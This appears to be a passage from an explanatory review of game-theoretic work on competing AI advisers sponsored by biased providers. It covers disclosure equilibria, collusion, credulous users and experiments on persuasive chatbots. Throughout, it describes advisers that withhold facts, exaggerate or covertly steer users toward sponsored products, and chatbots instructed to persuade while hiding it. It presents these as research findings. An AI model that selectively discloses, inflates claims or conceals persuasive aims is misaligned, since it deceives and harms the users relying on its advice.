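The court with two prosecutors also has a good equilibrium, in which both disclose everything. Neither gains by changing his own reports, because that wouldn't change what the judge learns. Each gets 4/3, which is less than the 5/3 he would get if both stayed silent, but neither can bring that about alone.

By the same argument, an equilibrium exists whenever at least two advisers can each disclose enough for the user to act optimally. Collina and colleagues credit this argument to Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica, and add that Hossain and colleagues extended it to groups in which no adviser can disclose everything alone. If messages can be long enough, these advisers can spread the information among themselves with an error-correcting code, so the user can still recover it when any one adviser deviates.

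We can learn very little about a market from the existence of a good equilibrium, because full disclosure is an equilibrium even when all the advisers would prefer to hide the facts. It is an equilibrium both in the court with two prosecutors and in the court with a prosecutor and a defender, so its existence does not distinguish them. Theorem 1 does, because it applies to every equilibrium. With a prosecutor and a defender, the judge gets at least 2 in every equilibrium.

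This leaves open whether providers reach an equilibrium. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their game is highly complex and that equilibria are computationally hard to find even in simpler games.

### Choosing one adviser after a trial

A hospital may test several models and then sign a contract with one. Collina and colleagues analyse this as a separate game. The providers fix their rules, the user works out what each adviser would be worth to her on its own, and she then consults only the best one. The providers she rejects still have a stake in what she does. For example, the maker of drug A wants the doctor to prescribe A even if she consults another provider's model.

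In this game too, Theorem 6 guarantees the user at least B − 2ε in every equilibrium. It still requires market alignment, but not the identical induced distribution condition. If the user were getting less than B − 2ε, any adviser that switched to C* would become her best option, and she would consult that adviser alone. The outcome would then be the same whichever adviser switched, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The bound therefore no longer depends on whether an aligned adviser could lead her to her best action. If advisers can answer only one yes-or-no question, the benchmark is whatever an aligned adviser could achieve with one such answer.

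For the judge, the selection game works much like an auction. Suppose the prosecutor offers to clear 40 of the 100 innocent defendants. If the judge chose him, her utility would be 1.8, his would be 1.53 and the defender's 0.27. The defender can outbid him by reporting all the innocent defendants truthfully and calling only 59 of the 200 guilty ones innocent. This gives the judge slightly more than 1.8, so she switches, which raises the defender's utility to 0.86 and cuts the prosecutor's to 0.94. The prosecutor then does better by offering to clear 42 innocent defendants, which wins her back. As long as the judge gets less than 2, the adviser she has rejected gains by offering her a little more.

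Collina and colleagues note that the theorem also holds without full market alignment, as long as the weighted average of the advisers' utilities tracks the user's utility on outcomes that can occur in equilibrium or under C*. For example, a mismatch over a drug that no sensible doctor would prescribe cannot weaken the guarantee.

They tested the bound by computing equilibria for small versions of this game, with five or six advisers and a handful of states and actions. The user's utility in her worst equilibrium was never below B − 2ε. In some cases with ε above zero, it equaled B − 2ε, so no general proof could improve on the bound. In most cases she did better, and going from one adviser to two usually brought a large gain. These calculations used tables of utilities, so they check the theorem but don't show how deployed models behave.

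### Agreements between providers

A Nash equilibrium rules out only the gains that one provider could make by acting alone. The theorem doesn't cover two providers that agree to withhold the same fact, because both change their rules at once.

The advisers' incentive to make such an agreement depends on the weights. If market alignment is exact and the user already gets the most that all the available information allows, the advisers' weighted total payoff is as high as it can be, so no agreement can make every adviser with a positive weight better off unless they also pay one another.

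Payments between providers change this when biases differ in strength. In the earlier example, B's adviser gets 6 points per sale, A's gets 2, and A is the better drug for 30% of patients. Under full disclosure, A's adviser gets 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6 and B's gets 1 + 0.7 × 6 = 5.2. If both say nothing, the doctor prescribes B to everybody, so A's adviser gets 0.7 and B's gets 6.7. Silence therefore gains B's provider 1.5 and loses A's provider 0.9. If the points are money, a payment of 1.2 from B's provider to A's would leave both ahead. The doctor's utility would still fall from 1 to 0.7, even though market alignment holds exactly. With equal bonuses of 2 points, silence would reduce the advisers' combined utility from 4 to 3.4, so no payment between their providers could leave both better off.

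Such a deal must be enforceable, since A's provider would rather take the money and disclose anyway. It must also include every provider that would gain by disclosing. Gentzkow and Kamenica compared competing senders with colluding ones in a related model and, according to *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021), found that the receiver learns more when the senders compete.

### Facts that only one adviser knows

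So far, all the advisers have had the same information. The proof depends on this, because each adviser has to be able to switch to the same ideal rule.

Suppose only A's adviser knows which drug is better for each patient, and B's adviser knows no more than the doctor. The utilities haven't changed, so market alignment still holds exactly. But A's adviser can return to the rule that earned it 1.9 as the doctor's only adviser. B's adviser would benefit from revealing which patients need B, but it doesn't know who they are. The doctor is then right 70% of the time, the same as with no advice.

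*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* therefore replaces the aligned benchmark with a weaker one, the best that a perfectly aligned provider could do for the user with information that all the providers share. If the state is a list of independent facts and each provider knows some of them, the shared information is the set of facts they all know. More generally, a signal z counts as shared if every provider j can reproduce its relation to the state y from its own data xⱼ:

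Pr(z | y) = Pr(fⱼ(xⱼ) = z | y),

where fⱼ may add random noise. If one provider has a test that is right 90% of the time and another has a test that is right 80% of the time, the first can imitate the second by occasionally flipping its result. The benchmark then credits the user with an 80% test.

In the drug example with one informed adviser, the shared information is only the doctor's prior, so the benchmark is 0.7. The doctor gets exactly 0.7, so the theorem holds but doesn't help her. A drug company's model would have the most to hide in its proprietary data, and competition of this kind gives it no incentive to disclose that data unless a rival has it too.

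*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* also relaxes the market alignment requirement, so that only some group of the providers has to satisfy it. The benchmark depends on what the members of that group have in common, so a badly biased or poorly informed newcomer can't reduce the guarantee. A smaller group may also share more facts than the whole market, which would raise the benchmark as long as the group's biases still cancel.

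### What other theories of competition assume

Economists have long asked whether competition brings out information, and their answers depend on what the competitors want and can do. In 1986, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied disclosure in a setting where an interested party can withhold evidence but can't fake it. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) cites them for showing that competition can promote disclosure. The user in Milgrom and Roberts's model can rely on a report because it is verifiable, whereas in Collina and colleagues' model an adviser can say anything, and the user relies on knowing the rule the adviser follows.

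Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) made the strong assumption that each sender can add any information it likes to whatever the receiver will learn from the others. Under this assumption, competition never reduces what she learns. She may still learn little, though, since two silent prosecutors tell her no less than one silent prosecutor would.

Directly opposed interests give a stronger result. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, study senders whose utilities always add up to zero. Any sender can reveal the state and get the utility of full disclosure, and because the utilities sum to zero, no sender can get more than that in equilibrium. But if one sender left the receiver in doubt, some sender could get more by sending an almost conclusive message. The receiver therefore learns the state in every equilibrium.

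The exception is when no sender cares how well the receiver can tell two states apart. This happens when every sender's utility changes linearly as the receiver's belief moves from one state to the other. More information then leaves each sender's average utility unchanged, because the receiver's beliefs average out to her prior. Ravindran and Cui regard such cases as rare coincidences.

Collina and colleagues object that with a standard receiver this condition requires a different best action in every state, which is impossible when there are more states than actions. The objection matters less than it seems, because Ravindran and Cui also show that a receiver with a finite list of actions will learn enough to take her best one, barring coincidental ties. She may fail to distinguish two states, but only if she would take the same action in both.

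More importantly, the theorems differ in what they assume the senders want, and neither theorem covers every case the other does. The prosecutor's and defender's utilities add up to the judge's, which is not a constant, so the zero-sum result does not apply to them. Suppose instead that two drug advisers get 2 points for each sale of their sponsor's drug and nothing for a correct prescription. No weighted combination of their utilities depends on which drug is better, so the alignment error is at least 1/2 and Theorem 1 gives the doctor no guarantee. But the advisers' interests are exactly opposed, so by Ravindran and Cui's theorem she learns the truth in every equilibrium.

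If each of these advisers also got 0.01 points for a correct prescription, market alignment would hold exactly, with a weight of 50 on each adviser. Theorem 1 can therefore protect the user even if the advisers care very little about her, as long as their biases cancel, but it gives no protection if they don't care about her at all.

Ravindran and Cui's result can fail when senders have only a narrow choice of experiments, and zero-sum competition may then reduce what the receiver learns. They also discuss models in which each sender can reveal only its own part of the state, and the only equilibrium does not fully reveal the state. This agrees with the drug example in which only one adviser was informed.

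Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, study experts whose interests are uncertain rather than opposed. A policymaker must decide on a policy that is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. Each of her two experts shares her aims with a small probability q and otherwise always wants the policy. If she inspects both experts' rules for making recommendations and then listens to only one expert, she makes the right decision every time in every equilibrium, however small q is. This no longer holds if q is zero, and both experts can then recommend the policy regardless of the facts.

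If she listens to both experts, she can do much worse. In one equilibrium, every biased expert always recommends the policy, and when q is small she is right only slightly more than half the time. A biased expert has no reason to switch, because if his rival is also biased, the policy is already adopted, and if his rival is honest and the policy is harmful, he can't get it adopted. Gradwohl and colleagues conclude that a user may do well to consult only one adviser even when she could consult more. Collina and colleagues' result doesn't require any chance that an adviser shares the user's aims, or any uncertainty about rivals. It does require the advisers' biases to cancel out, which they don't here because both biased experts favor the policy.

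Competition may also make commitment unattractive to the advisers. In another example from Gradwohl and colleagues, a regulator can consult one of two lobbyists, each with a different reason to want restrictions on e-cigarettes. A lobbyist without a rival gets a payoff of 0.9 if he can commit to a rule and 0.5 if he can't. With a rival, each lobbyist gets 0.4 under commitment. Without commitment, there is an equilibrium in which both reveal nothing and each gets 0.5. Providers in a competitive market might therefore prefer to remain free to change how their advisers behave, and the user would lose the protection that depends on commitment.

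AI safety via debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, also uses competition between AI systems. As Collina and colleagues describe it, two AIs take turns arguing about a claim and a human picks the winner. But here each AI cares only about winning, so the game is zero-sum. Debate's proponents hope that honesty will be the equilibrium strategy, because it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

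The human in a debate must be able to recognise a successful refutation, whereas the user in Theorem 1 must know the advisers' rules and draw the right inferences from them. In later theoretical work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues look for problems on which an honest debater with limited computing power can win before a judge who consults human judgement only a limited number of times. The advisers in Collina and colleagues' model want to influence what the user does, rather than to be declared right. They may share some of her goals, and she may have many actions to choose from, whereas a debate judge picks between two sides.

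## Users who misread messages or choose imperfectly

So far, the judge and the doctor have worked out exactly what each message implied and then taken the best action. Real users can fail at either step. A doctor may understand that drug A has a 60% chance of being better for her patient and still prescribe B at the end of a long shift. Or she may read "A is the better drug" on her screen and simply believe it. Collina and colleagues extend their result to users who choose imperfectly, but the extension does not help users who believe whatever they read.

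### Choosing badly on correct beliefs

A common economic model of imperfect choice is *quantal response*, in which people take better actions more often, but not always. Let μ_a be the user's expected utility from action a, given everything she has read. She takes that action with probability

P(a) = exp(λμ_a) / Σ exp(λμ_b),

where the sum runs over all her possible actions b. The number λ measures her precision. At λ = 0 she picks at random, and as λ grows she comes closer to always taking the best action. With λ = 14 and a 60% belief in drug A, the doctor prescribes A about 94% of the time. If she is exactly undecided, she prescribes each drug half the time.

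Collina and colleagues prove that this imprecision lowers the user's expected utility by at most log|A|/λ, where |A| is the number of actions and the logarithm is natural. For two drugs and λ = 14, the bound is about 0.05.

A little imprecision can even help the doctor against a single adviser. Under the rule that earned the drug adviser 1.9, she was exactly 50% sure that a patient needed A whenever the adviser named it. With λ = 14, she would then prescribe A only half the time, and the adviser's average would drop to 1.3. The adviser has to reveal more to give her a clearer reason to prescribe A. Its best rule now names A for about 18 of the 70 patients who need B, down from 30. The adviser then earns 1.75, and the doctor is right for about 82 patients in 100, up from 70. Collina and colleagues therefore suggest that a fully rational user might commit to quantal response.

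Their user also follows a *straightforward conversation rule*. In every round she truthfully tells each adviser the utility she currently expects from each action. She does not choose her questions strategically.

### What happens to the guarantee

Theorem 1 required that an aligned adviser could lead the user to exactly the right action, so that it made no difference which adviser switched to the ideal rule. Suppose an adviser can only bring her close. Her estimates may then differ slightly depending on which adviser switched, and if the two drugs are nearly tied, a user who always takes the best action could prescribe A in one case and B in the other. Under quantal response, a small change in her estimates changes her probabilities only a little. If her estimates are always within ε_u of the truth, Collina and colleagues show that the distributions of outcomes differ by at most

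δ = exp(4λε_u) − 1.

Their Theorem 2 then guarantees her U(C\*) − 2ε − δ in every equilibrium among the providers. C\* is a reference rule that any adviser could switch to, U(C\*) is what she would get from an adviser using it alone, and ε is the alignment error. The proof again considers one adviser switching at a time, and δ accounts for differences in which adviser switches.

The proof is looser than Theorem 1's in one step, where it equates the user's utility after an adviser switches with what that adviser alone would give her. A strategic user could get at least that much by ignoring the other advisers, but this user keeps listening to them. Because she interprets their messages correctly, listening should not make her estimates worse on average, although the proof does not spell this out.

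To bound ε_u, Collina and colleagues take the straightforward conversation rule as C\*, so that the adviser also reports its honest estimates in each round. They use a result by Aaronson from 2005, which they extended in earlier work to many actions. It shows that the two sides' estimates come within ζ of each other, except with probability p, after

K = 3|A| / (ζ²p)

rounds. But two people can agree and both be badly informed. Suppose drug A is better exactly when two genetic markers match. The doctor has tested for one marker and the adviser knows the other, and each marker is present in half of all patients, independently of the other. Both sides then report a 50% chance for each drug. They agree from the first round and learn nothing, although together they know the answer.

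The *information substitutes condition* excludes such cases. Write err(·) for the mean squared error of the best estimate of an action's utility from the information in the brackets, x_A for what the user has observed and x_B for what the advisers have observed. The condition requires

err(x_B) − err(x_A, x_B) ≤ err(nothing) − err(x_A).

In words, the user's observations must improve the estimate less when the advisers' observations are already known. This must hold for every action and within any subset of cases that the conversation might leave possible. Two noisy tests for the same marker could satisfy the condition, but the example of the two matching markers violates it because the doctor's test is useless alone and decisive in combination. Frongillo and colleagues show that when the condition holds, agreement within ζ implies estimates within 10ζ^(1/3) of the truth.

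Theorem 5 puts these pieces together. Let OPT be the utility the user would get if she knew everything that she and the advisers have observed. In every equilibrium she gets at least

OPT − 2ε − [2(ε_u + p) + exp(4λε_u) − 1 + p] − log|A|/λ, with ε_u = 10ζ^(1/3).

The term 2ε is the alignment error, as in Theorem 1. The square bracket is the estimation error. Its first part is the loss from acting on slightly wrong estimates, and the rest is δ with an allowance for conversations that fail to reach agreement. The final term is the loss from imprecise choice. More precise choice shrinks this term but increases the exponential, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a user who always takes the action that looks best.

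### The bound in numbers

Take two actions, λ = 14 and a failure probability p of 0.01. For ε_u to be 0.001, ζ^(1/3) must be 0.0001, so ζ is 10⁻¹² and the number of rounds is

K = 3 × 2 / (10⁻²⁴ × 0.01) = 6 × 10²⁶.

At a billion rounds per second, this conversation would last about 19 billion years. Even after that many rounds, the terms in square brackets add up to 0.022 + 0.058 + 0.01, or about 0.09. With the 0.05 for imprecise choice, the user could lose up to 0.14, even though the advisers' biases cancel exactly.

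The doctor's own guarantee is weaker still. The theorem assumes that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, but the drug advisers' payoffs go up to 3. Dividing those payoffs by 3 to fit this range triples the weights in the market alignment condition, which triples δ. The doctor's guarantee is then about 0.73, hardly better than the 0.7 she would get by prescribing B to everyone.

Halving ε_u takes 64 times as many rounds of conversation. The largest possible error is 1, and with p at 0.01, the formula puts ε_u below that only after 600 million rounds. It therefore gives no information about a chat of even ten thousand messages.

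Actual conversations may need far fewer rounds than the formula gives. In the drug example, an adviser that follows the straightforward rule reports a utility of 1 for the better drug and 0 for the other, so the doctor knows the answer after one message. The formula gives such a large number because it has to cover every prior that satisfies the substitutes condition. It shows that the user's loss shrinks towards 2ε in the limit, as conversations get longer and her precision rises slowly enough, but it doesn't predict how long a conversation has to be.

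This user knows the advisers' rules, and her estimates are true conditional expectations given the whole transcript, so she always draws correct conclusions from what she reads. If an adviser reversed every report, she would decode the reports as the judge did, and could go wrong only afterwards, by choosing the wrong drug by accident. Theorem 5 therefore does not cover a user who takes a false statement at face value.

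### When a literal lie pays

Suppose the doctor believes every message she sees, and her only source is the adviser sponsored by A's maker. It tells her "A is the better drug" for all 100 patients, and the adviser averages 2.3 points. She prescribes A every time and is right for 30 patients. With no adviser she would have been right for 70, so the advice leaves her worse off, which would not happen to a user who knows the adviser's rule.

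The adviser can exploit a credulous doctor without losing anything on better-informed ones. Suppose it says "A is much the better drug" for the 30 patients who need A and for 30 of those who need B, and "A is the better drug" for the other 40, who all need B. A credulous doctor prescribes A every time. A doctor who knows the rule understands that the weaker phrase means B, and gives the adviser the same 1.9 as before. The adviser therefore gains by lying to credulous doctors, however few there are.

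Financial analysts' inflated recommendations led Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, to study a market with both kinds of reader. The state is a number x, and every reader wants to choose an action equal to x. The sender wants the average action to be x + b, where b is his bias, and he cannot commit to a rule in advance. A fraction α of the readers take his report m literally, and the others work out what it means in equilibrium. The average action is then αm + (1 − α)x. Setting this equal to x + b gives

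m = x + b/α.

The sender gets exactly the average he wants, so he has no reason to change his report.

For example, suppose the state is the best dose of a drug, the adviser wants doses to be 2 mg too high on average, and a quarter of doctors are credulous. The adviser then exaggerates by 8 mg. If a patient needs 20 mg, it reports 28, credulous doctors prescribe 28, the others prescribe 20, and the average is 22. If a doctor's loss is the square of her error, each credulous doctor loses 64, which averages 16 over all doctors. If every doctor were credulous, the adviser would exaggerate by only 2 mg and the average loss would be 4. In general, the average loss is b²/α, where b is the average excess dose the adviser wants and α is the share of credulous doctors, so the loss rises as credulous doctors become rarer.

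This pattern holds only if there is no upper limit to what the sender can plausibly report. Kartik and colleagues note that with a limit, the sender can reveal the state fully only up to some threshold. Doses surely have such a limit.

The other readers benefit because they learn x exactly, whereas with a fixed bias, no commitment and no credulous readers, some information would be lost in every equilibrium. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, likewise find that when the audience may be naive, language becomes inflated and actions biased, but the information transmitted becomes more precise.

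Kartik and colleagues consider banks that both publish research and sell investment services. If all investors were strategic, a bank would want to separate the two businesses, because its conflict of interest would only make its research less informative. When some investors are credulous, the bank can profit from the conflict and may not separate the businesses voluntarily. They see this as a possible reason to make separation compulsory.

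Only a large penalty stops the adviser from exaggerating. If all doctors are credulous and the adviser loses γ points for each milligram by which it overstates the dose, its best exaggeration is b − γ/2. With b = 2, a penalty of 1 point per milligram reduces the exaggeration from 2 mg to 1.5 mg, and only a penalty of at least 4 eliminates it. *Who Says What* (2026), which models communication in networks, also finds that a sender misreports to a naive neighbour even when misreporting is penalised.

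### A credulous doctor with two advisers

The doctor could instead consult both drug advisers, believing them when they agree and tossing a coin when they don't. Each adviser does best by recommending its sponsor's drug for every patient, which gives it 1.5 points on average. If only one adviser became honest, its average would fall to 1.15 for A's adviser or 1.35 for B's. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to always recommend their sponsors' drugs. The doctor is then right for 50 in 100 patients, compared with 30 when she consulted A's adviser alone and 70 if she ignored both.

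Market alignment holds exactly in this example, and a user who read the messages correctly would get a payoff of 1 in every equilibrium. The proof of that guarantee relies on the user being able to ignore every adviser except one that has switched to honest advice. The credulous doctor can't do this because she doesn't know which adviser is honest. She would be right for 85 patients in 100 if A's adviser switched, and for 65 if B's did.

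Evidence that nobody can fake would help the doctor. Milgrom and Roberts also considered an unsophisticated reader who accepts the evidence in front of her without asking what is missing. Such a reader can be protected if the parties informing her have sufficiently opposed interests, because a party hurt by an omission can supply the missing fact. In the doctor's case, B's adviser would have to produce something she can check, such as a trial result, rather than another assertion.

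### Do people discount biased AI advice?

According to a review in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026), some earlier laboratory studies found that people trust a sender too much even when they know his incentives, and others found that they trust him too little. Several experiments from 2026 tested the same question with AI. Each participant dealt with a single adviser, so the results are evidence about how people read a biased message, but not about whether a rival adviser would correct it.

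In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people in the United States chose an e-book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers marked a fifth of the books as sponsored at random, so sponsorship was unrelated to quality. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column gives the average share of their answers that were correct, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

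| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showing sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

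The warning and labels had no statistically significant effect on what people chose. The researchers sized the groups to detect a difference of about 10 points, so a smaller effect may exist. They also recruited the warned group two weeks after the unwarned one. People who knew that the chatbot was promoting certain books still chose those books twice as often as people who saw neutral descriptions.

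Outright fabrication was rare. The techniques most strongly associated with success were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. A reader who takes messages literally is easy to model, but people evidently also fail to allow for selective emphasis.

Participants' losses are hard to judge from this experiment, because one novel may be as enjoyable as another. Participants the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. But the share who kept it fell by about 5 percentage points once they learned that the chatbot had steered them.

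Investment choices give a clearer measure of harm. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, offered participants two funds that tracked the same imaginary index but charged different fees. The same investment always paid more in one fund, whatever the index did, though this was hard to see. Compared with no advice, a chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by 29.3 points. Participants earned more money for better investment decisions, according to the University of Bayreuth (2026), so they had a reason to take care.

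In another version, the chatbot belonged to the investor's bank, and participants learned that the bank had a financial interest in their choice. A second participant played the bank and received a bonus if the investor picked the promoted fund. The chatbot influenced choices just as much as before. Because a random draw decided which fund it promoted, its recommendation alone did not indicate which fund was better. An investor who understood this would have relied only on arguments about fees that she could check. When the bank's chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of correct choices was 13.6 percentage points lower than when human advisers without financial training, working on commission, did the same.

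More specific disclosure had a larger effect in an experiment on political persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without any label, the chatbot moved their views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label saying the content was AI-generated made no meaningful difference, and nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. Their views moved by 6.3 points.

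The bank's customers learned about an interest, while this group learned something closer to the conversation rule, which the user in Theorem 1 has to know. That may explain the stronger effect, but the experiments also differ in subject and in what they measured. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cannot tell which part of the disclosure mattered, and they warn that its effect may fade as people get used to it. The remaining 6.3 points do not necessarily reflect a mistake, since the chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence, and some of its arguments may have been good.

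In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a helpful track record made AI advisers more persuasive but had no such effect for human ones. This fits the earlier concern about agents that remember a user between sessions.

Discounting can also make people less accurate, as judged by expert consensus. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control is beneficial. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to talk them out of it. Some participants first read a warning that the model's training data favoured the opposing party, with a photograph of the head of OpenAI beside one of that party's politicians. The warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). Of the participants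 who read it, 22.1% gave up their view entirely, compared with 34.4% of those who did not. Those who read the warning also wrote more and argued more, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

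## When one model must serve many users

A drug company's model answers many doctors, and the company may value some of them more than others. A provider may even want one user to know a fact and another not to. Collina and colleagues left open how competition affects users who differ. Collina, Goel, Roth and Shi study this question in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, again assuming that conversation rules are fixed and users reason correctly. They find that the effect depends on whether a provider can use a different rule with each user.

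### A rule for each user, or one rule for all

The providers fix their rules first, as in the game where a hospital signs with one model after a trial. Each user then picks one provider, questions its adviser and acts. A user's utility depends only on her own action and the state, while a provider's utility depends on the state and on what all the users do.

In the *personalized game*, every provider fixes a separate rule for each user, and each user sees only the rules meant for her. Chatbots with user accounts work roughly like this, since they can remember past conversations and build a profile from other data, such as browser history. In the *anonymous game*, every provider fixes one public rule for everybody. This describes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and anonymous API access.

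The theorem for the personalized game assumes *Weak Market Alignment*. Each provider's utility must break up into separate pieces, one for each user:

| Uⱼ(a₁, …, aₙ, y) − (Σᵢ λⱼᵢFⱼᵢ(aᵢ, y) + cⱼ) | ≤ ε_P.

Here Fⱼᵢ scores user i's action from provider j's point of view, and the non-negative weight λⱼᵢ measures how much provider j cares about her. Each user's own utility must also be close to a non-negative combination of the providers' scores for her:

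| uᵢ(aᵢ, y) − (Σⱼ wⱼᵢFⱼᵢ(aᵢ, y) + cᵢ) | ≤ ε_U.

This is the market alignment condition from the single-user case, applied to each user separately. Any provider with a positive weight wⱼᵢ in the combination must also care at least a little about that user.

The two drug companies meet the condition exactly, no matter how much more they value some doctors than others, because for every doctor the average of the two scores is her own utility plus 1. A political sponsor that only cares whether its candidate wins would not meet it, because the value of one vote to the sponsor depends on how everyone else votes.

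*Strong Market Alignment* reverses the relation and builds each provider's utility out of the users' utilities:

| Uⱼ(a₁, …, aₙ, y) − (Σᵢ λⱼᵢuᵢ(aᵢ, y) + cⱼ) | ≤ ε.

Every user must also have a positive weight with at least one provider. If ε is zero, no provider ever gains from a user's bad decision. The strong condition implies the weak one but not the reverse, and Collina, Goel, Roth and Shi found the strong one harder to satisfy in survey data. The drug companies are far from satisfying it, since A's maker earns 2 points when a doctor prescribes A to a patient who needs B. Even with a single doctor, the best fit has an error of 1.

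### Why a separate rule protects each user

Suppose a doctor gets less than her benchmark, which again counts only information that the providers share. Any of them could replace its rule for her, and only for her, with the ideal one. She would move to that provider, and the other users would carry on as before because they see only their own rules. In equilibrium this switch can't pay, so for every provider j

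λⱼᵢE_sw[Fⱼᵢ] ≤ λⱼᵢE_eq[Fⱼᵢ] + 2ε_P.

The scores for all the other users are the same on both sides and have cancelled. The proof then divides by λⱼᵢ, multiplies by wⱼᵢ and adds up over the providers, which turns the scores into the doctor's own utility, much as in Theorem 1. The result is Theorem 3.1. In every equilibrium of the personalized game, user i gets at least

uᵢ(C*ᵢ) − 2ε_U − 2ε_P Σⱼ wⱼᵢ/λⱼᵢ,

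where uᵢ(C*ᵢ) is her benchmark.

If ε_P is zero, the rural doctor is protected even when a provider cares a million times more about a hospital specialist. Otherwise, the weights matter a great deal. Suppose the wⱼᵢ add up to 1 and every provider spreads its weight evenly over n users, so that each λⱼᵢ is 1/n. The last term is then 2nε_P, so with 1,000 users, an ε_P of 0.0005 is enough to remove the whole guarantee. To keep the guarantee, providers with millions of users would have to value each user's action almost completely independently of the others.

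### Two voters and a polling station

Theorem 4.1 shows that Weak Market Alignment is not enough in the anonymous game. The proof uses an abstract example, which a story about voting can illustrate. Two voters support rival parties, and each party sponsors an adviser. Voting takes place at one of 11 stations, all equally likely, and only the advisers know which. A voter gets 1 for going to the right station, 0.1 for staying at home and 0 for going to the wrong station. Party 1's adviser gets 1/3 if voter 1 reaches the right station and 2/3 if voter 2 stays at home. Party 2's adviser has the same payoffs with the voters swapped, so each adviser values keeping the rival party's voter uninformed twice as much as informing its own.

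Party 1's provider wants voter 1 to find the polling station, and party 2's provider wants her to stay at home. Weak Market Alignment holds exactly because her utility equals the first provider's score plus 0.1 times the second's.

Suppose both advisers say nothing. A guess is right one time in 11 and is worth about 0.09, so both voters stay at home and get 0.1, while each provider gets 2/3. Now let one provider switch to any public rule that reveals something. The voters have the same information and the same preferences, so they respond alike. If p is the probability that they leave home, the provider gets at most

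p/3 + 2(1 − p)/3 = (2 − p)/3,

which is below 2/3 whenever p is above zero. Neither provider gains by speaking, so silence is an equilibrium, although each voter would get 1 from an aligned adviser. The proof works for any payoffs of this shape, with enough stations to make guessing worse than staying at home, so the voters' share of their benchmark can be as small as one likes.

Full disclosure by both providers is also an equilibrium, because if one went silent, the voters would consult the other. But each provider's payoff is only 1/3 under full disclosure, so both prefer the silent equilibrium.

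| Who learns the station | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Party 1's provider | Party 2's provider | Possible in the anonymous game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | Yes |
| Voter 1 only | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Voter 2 only | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Yes |

In the personalized game, the outcomes in the two middle rows become possible, and silence is no longer an equilibrium. Party 1's provider can inform voter 1 alone and raise its payoff from 2/3 to 1. Party 2's provider, whose payoff is now 0, can then inform voter 2 and get 1/3. Both voters end up with a payoff of 1, as Theorem 3.1 implies.

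The two voters want the same thing, so none of this depends on tailoring answers to their tastes. Personalization matters here because it lets a provider tell one user something without telling the other. An adviser that remembers a doctor likes short answers, but gives every doctor the same facts, would be no different here from an anonymous one.

The example also depends on a provider that wants opposite things from different users. Drug companies, however, want every doctor to prescribe their product. If the doctors all have the same preferences and information, they respond the same way to a public rule, and the anonymous game reduces to the single-user game, where each doctor is safe.

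### What restores the guarantee under one public rule

Theorem 4.3 restores it with Strong Market Alignment and a *user-dominant* rule, meaning one that is best for every user at once. Full disclosure is such a rule whenever messages can be long enough. In every equilibrium of the anonymous game, user i then gets at least

uᵢ(C*ᵢ) − 2ε/λ*ᵢ,

where λ*ᵢ is the largest weight that any provider in the group puts on her. If she were getting less, the provider that cares most about her could switch to full disclosure. She would gain, no other user would lose, and the provider's own utility would rise with theirs.

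For the two voters, the best fit has an error of 0.35 and a largest weight of 1/3. The formula therefore gives 1 − 2.1 = −1.1, which is too low to guarantee anything.

In Theorem 4.3, the group can be a single provider that puts some weight on every user, whatever its rivals want, so the result doesn't depend on biases cancelling out. If that provider were exactly aligned, it would tell every user the truth even without rivals. The theorem therefore covers a market that already contains a well-meaning provider, not the market of drug companies that motivated the research.

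When conversations are too short for full disclosure, an adviser can use the first round to ask the user what type she is, then follow the rule that is best for that type. Users have no reason to lie, because each does best under the rule for her own type. Theorem 4.4 uses this to recover a guarantee, again under Strong Market Alignment. The loss for each user includes the value of the lost round multiplied by the ratio of the other users' total weight to hers. With a million equally weighted users, the round must be worth almost nothing for the guarantee to be useful. The method would fail for the two voters, because voter 2 would say she was voter 1.

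### When a new user arrives

When a new user enters the market in the personalized game, existing users keep the same guarantee even if the new user's preferences break the alignment conditions (Theorem 5.1), but the new user gets no guarantee. The existing users keep theirs because a provider can still improve its rule for one of them without changing what the new user sees.

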